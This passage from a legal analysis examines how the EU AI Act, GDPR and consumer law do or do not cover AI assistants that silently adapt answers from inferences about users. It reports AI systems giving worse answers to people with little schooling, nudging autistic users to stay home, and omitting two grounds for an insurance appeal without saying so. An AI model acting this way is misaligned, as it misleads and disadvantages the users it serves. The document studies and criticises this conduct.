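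Most silent adaptation falls far short of causing significant harm, so Article 5 does not ban it. Nor does it ban most of what philosophers call manipulation, because none of their accounts requires significant harm. The legislators set the threshold high because Article 5 bans practices outright, even when they are done openly, and a total ban on every slightly deceptive influence would cover a good deal of advertising.

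Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include being tired or upset. Autism can count as a disability, but advice that nudges autistic people to stay at home does not exploit them in the usual sense. This ban also has the same requirement of significant harm.

### Telling people about AI and about emotion recognition

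Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires transparency but doesn't ban anything, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as its start date. Its best-known rule is that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. One notice at the start is enough. ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to an AI, so they learn nothing new from the notice, and the rule doesn't require a company to name the model that answered or to say that it switched models.

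The rule would also do little for people like Koko's recipients. It covers systems that interact directly with a person, and GPT-3's drafts went to a volunteer. Article 50 separately requires companies to add a machine-detectable mark to AI-generated text, but a recipient reading a message wouldn't see it. Visible labels are required only on text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and even that text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

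Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing silent adaptation. It requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. Under the definition in Article 3, this duty covers only systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images.

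A system like Aura, which analyzes faces through a webcam, would need to notify users if it infers how they feel, and so would a voice assistant that detects distress in a trembling voice. An assistant that infers the same distress from the words "I can't see the point of cooking for one" would not. The European Commission confirmed this reading in its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, which cover the same definition because Article 5 forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools. Under the guidelines, inferring emotions from the way a person types counts as emotion recognition, but inferring them from the content of a written text doesn't.

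The distinction between biometric data and text is clear enough for most products, but in the insurance case it depends on what the assistant measures. An assistant that timed the gaps between keystrokes would be using biometric data, while one that drew the same conclusion from typing errors in the finished message would be reading text.

The exhausted user also falls outside the definition because the Act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger and shame, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. An assistant could therefore watch a user's drooping eyelids through a camera, decide that the user was tired and shorten its answers, and Article 50(3) would not require it to say so.

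This definition fits the fears about emotion recognition, which mostly concerned cameras, dubious readings of facial expressions, and people who didn't know anyone was watching. Someone typing to a chatbot has chosen to send the words, but words usually reveal more than a face does. A camera might register that a man looks sad, while he might tell ChatGPT that his brother has died and that he hasn't slept since the funeral.

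In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would postpone many duties for high-risk systems and give existing AI systems longer to start marking the text and images they generate. The amendments would not change the definition of emotion recognition or the duty to disclose it. The Commission has also been working on guidance about Article 50, but guidance can only interpret the definition, and the word "biometric" makes it hard to include typed sentences.

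### What a user can learn under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and isn't limited to biometric data. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. A note that a user seems exhausted or suicidal is surely personal data too, whether or not it is true.

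The law calls making such a note automatically "profiling", which means using personal data to evaluate someone by automated means, for example to analyse or predict their health, interests or behaviour. When a company collects people's data, it must explain what it will use the data for, and the law's preamble adds that it should tell them about profiling and its consequences. In practice companies do this in a privacy policy, a standing disclosure that few people read.

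A company has to explain the logic behind an automated decision only when the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. In an Austrian case, a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to produce the result. A shorter answer from a chatbot would rarely affect someone that seriously, but an insurer's automated rejection of a claim might.

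The right of access is more useful for finding out what a system has concluded. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including inferences as well as facts they supplied, and the company normally has a month to reply. According to European data protection authorities, the right to take one's data to another service covers what people provided or generated by using the original service, but not what the company inferred from it. A "download my data" button may therefore produce less than a formal access request.

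A European user of ChatGPT could ask for any safety notes about them in this way, and demand a correction if a note was wrong. OpenAI could refuse in some cases, for instance if disclosure would endanger someone else. Notes about suicidal thoughts are also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. To process them, a company generally needs explicit consent or one of a few other justifications. Saving a life is one of these, but only when the person is unable to consent.

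The right of access covers only the data a company still holds. If a system guesses from a message that the user is tired, shortens its answer and doesn't store the guess, an access request a week later would return the conversation but not the guess. The law's principle of data minimisation, under which companies should not keep more personal data than they need, encourages them to discard such guesses quickly, but this leaves users with no record of them to inspect.

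### The adaptations that no rule covers

None of these rules fully covers a model that infers something from a person's words, uses it to give a substantially less thorough answer, keeps no record, and causes only modest harm. No provision of the AI Act applies. The GDPR requires a general notice, but without a record the user has no data to request. The Model Spec prohibits part of this behavior, but it covers only OpenAI's models, and OpenAI checks its own compliance. The unequal advice to autistic users and the less accurate answers to people with little schooling mostly fit this description, as does the insurance claim if the sum is small.

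Consumer law fills some of this gap. A 2005 EU directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers, by statement or omission, in ways likely to change their decisions about buying a product or using their rights under a contract. An insurer whose own assistant left out two grounds for appeal could breach the directive, even if the claim was only for a pair of glasses. The maker of an independent assistant that gave the same answer would face much less legal risk, because it has no insurance contract with the user. The directive may also apply to a menu that names the wrong model, since subscribers pay partly for the choice of model.

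The best argument for a new rule is that users can't protect themselves from something they have no reason to suspect. The current distinction between voice and text is also hard to justify. A company must disclose that it reads distress in a user's voice but not that it reads the same distress in a message, although the consequences for the user are identical and the message is often better evidence. And if an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people gives worse answers to everyone who spells poorly, the total harm could be large even though no single answer would interest a regulator.

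Opponents of mandatory disclosure can point out that language models adapt every reply to the user. Models answer in the language of the question, explain less to someone who uses technical terms, and avoid jokes with someone who is grieving. A law that required notice of each adaptation would put a notice on every reply, and people would learn to ignore the notices, as they have with cookie banners. Companies also often couldn't write accurate notices, because they don't know what their models have inferred.

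A more serious objection is about privacy. To prove that it had told users about its guesses, a company would have to record guesses that would otherwise have disappeared with the reply. The records would show which users had seemed drunk, depressed or poor, and when. Police and divorce lawyers would want access to them, and thieves might too.

These objections are convincing against a duty to announce every inference, but a narrower rule could avoid most of them. An assistant would have to say that it had left out something substantial, such as two grounds for appeal, but not what it had concluded about the user. A regulator could check compliance by sending the same question many times with and without typing errors, as Wohn and colleagues did with autism, so the company wouldn't need to keep a file on its real users. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as substantial,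 which would cause disputes, but courts already decide whether a business has left out something its customers needed to know.
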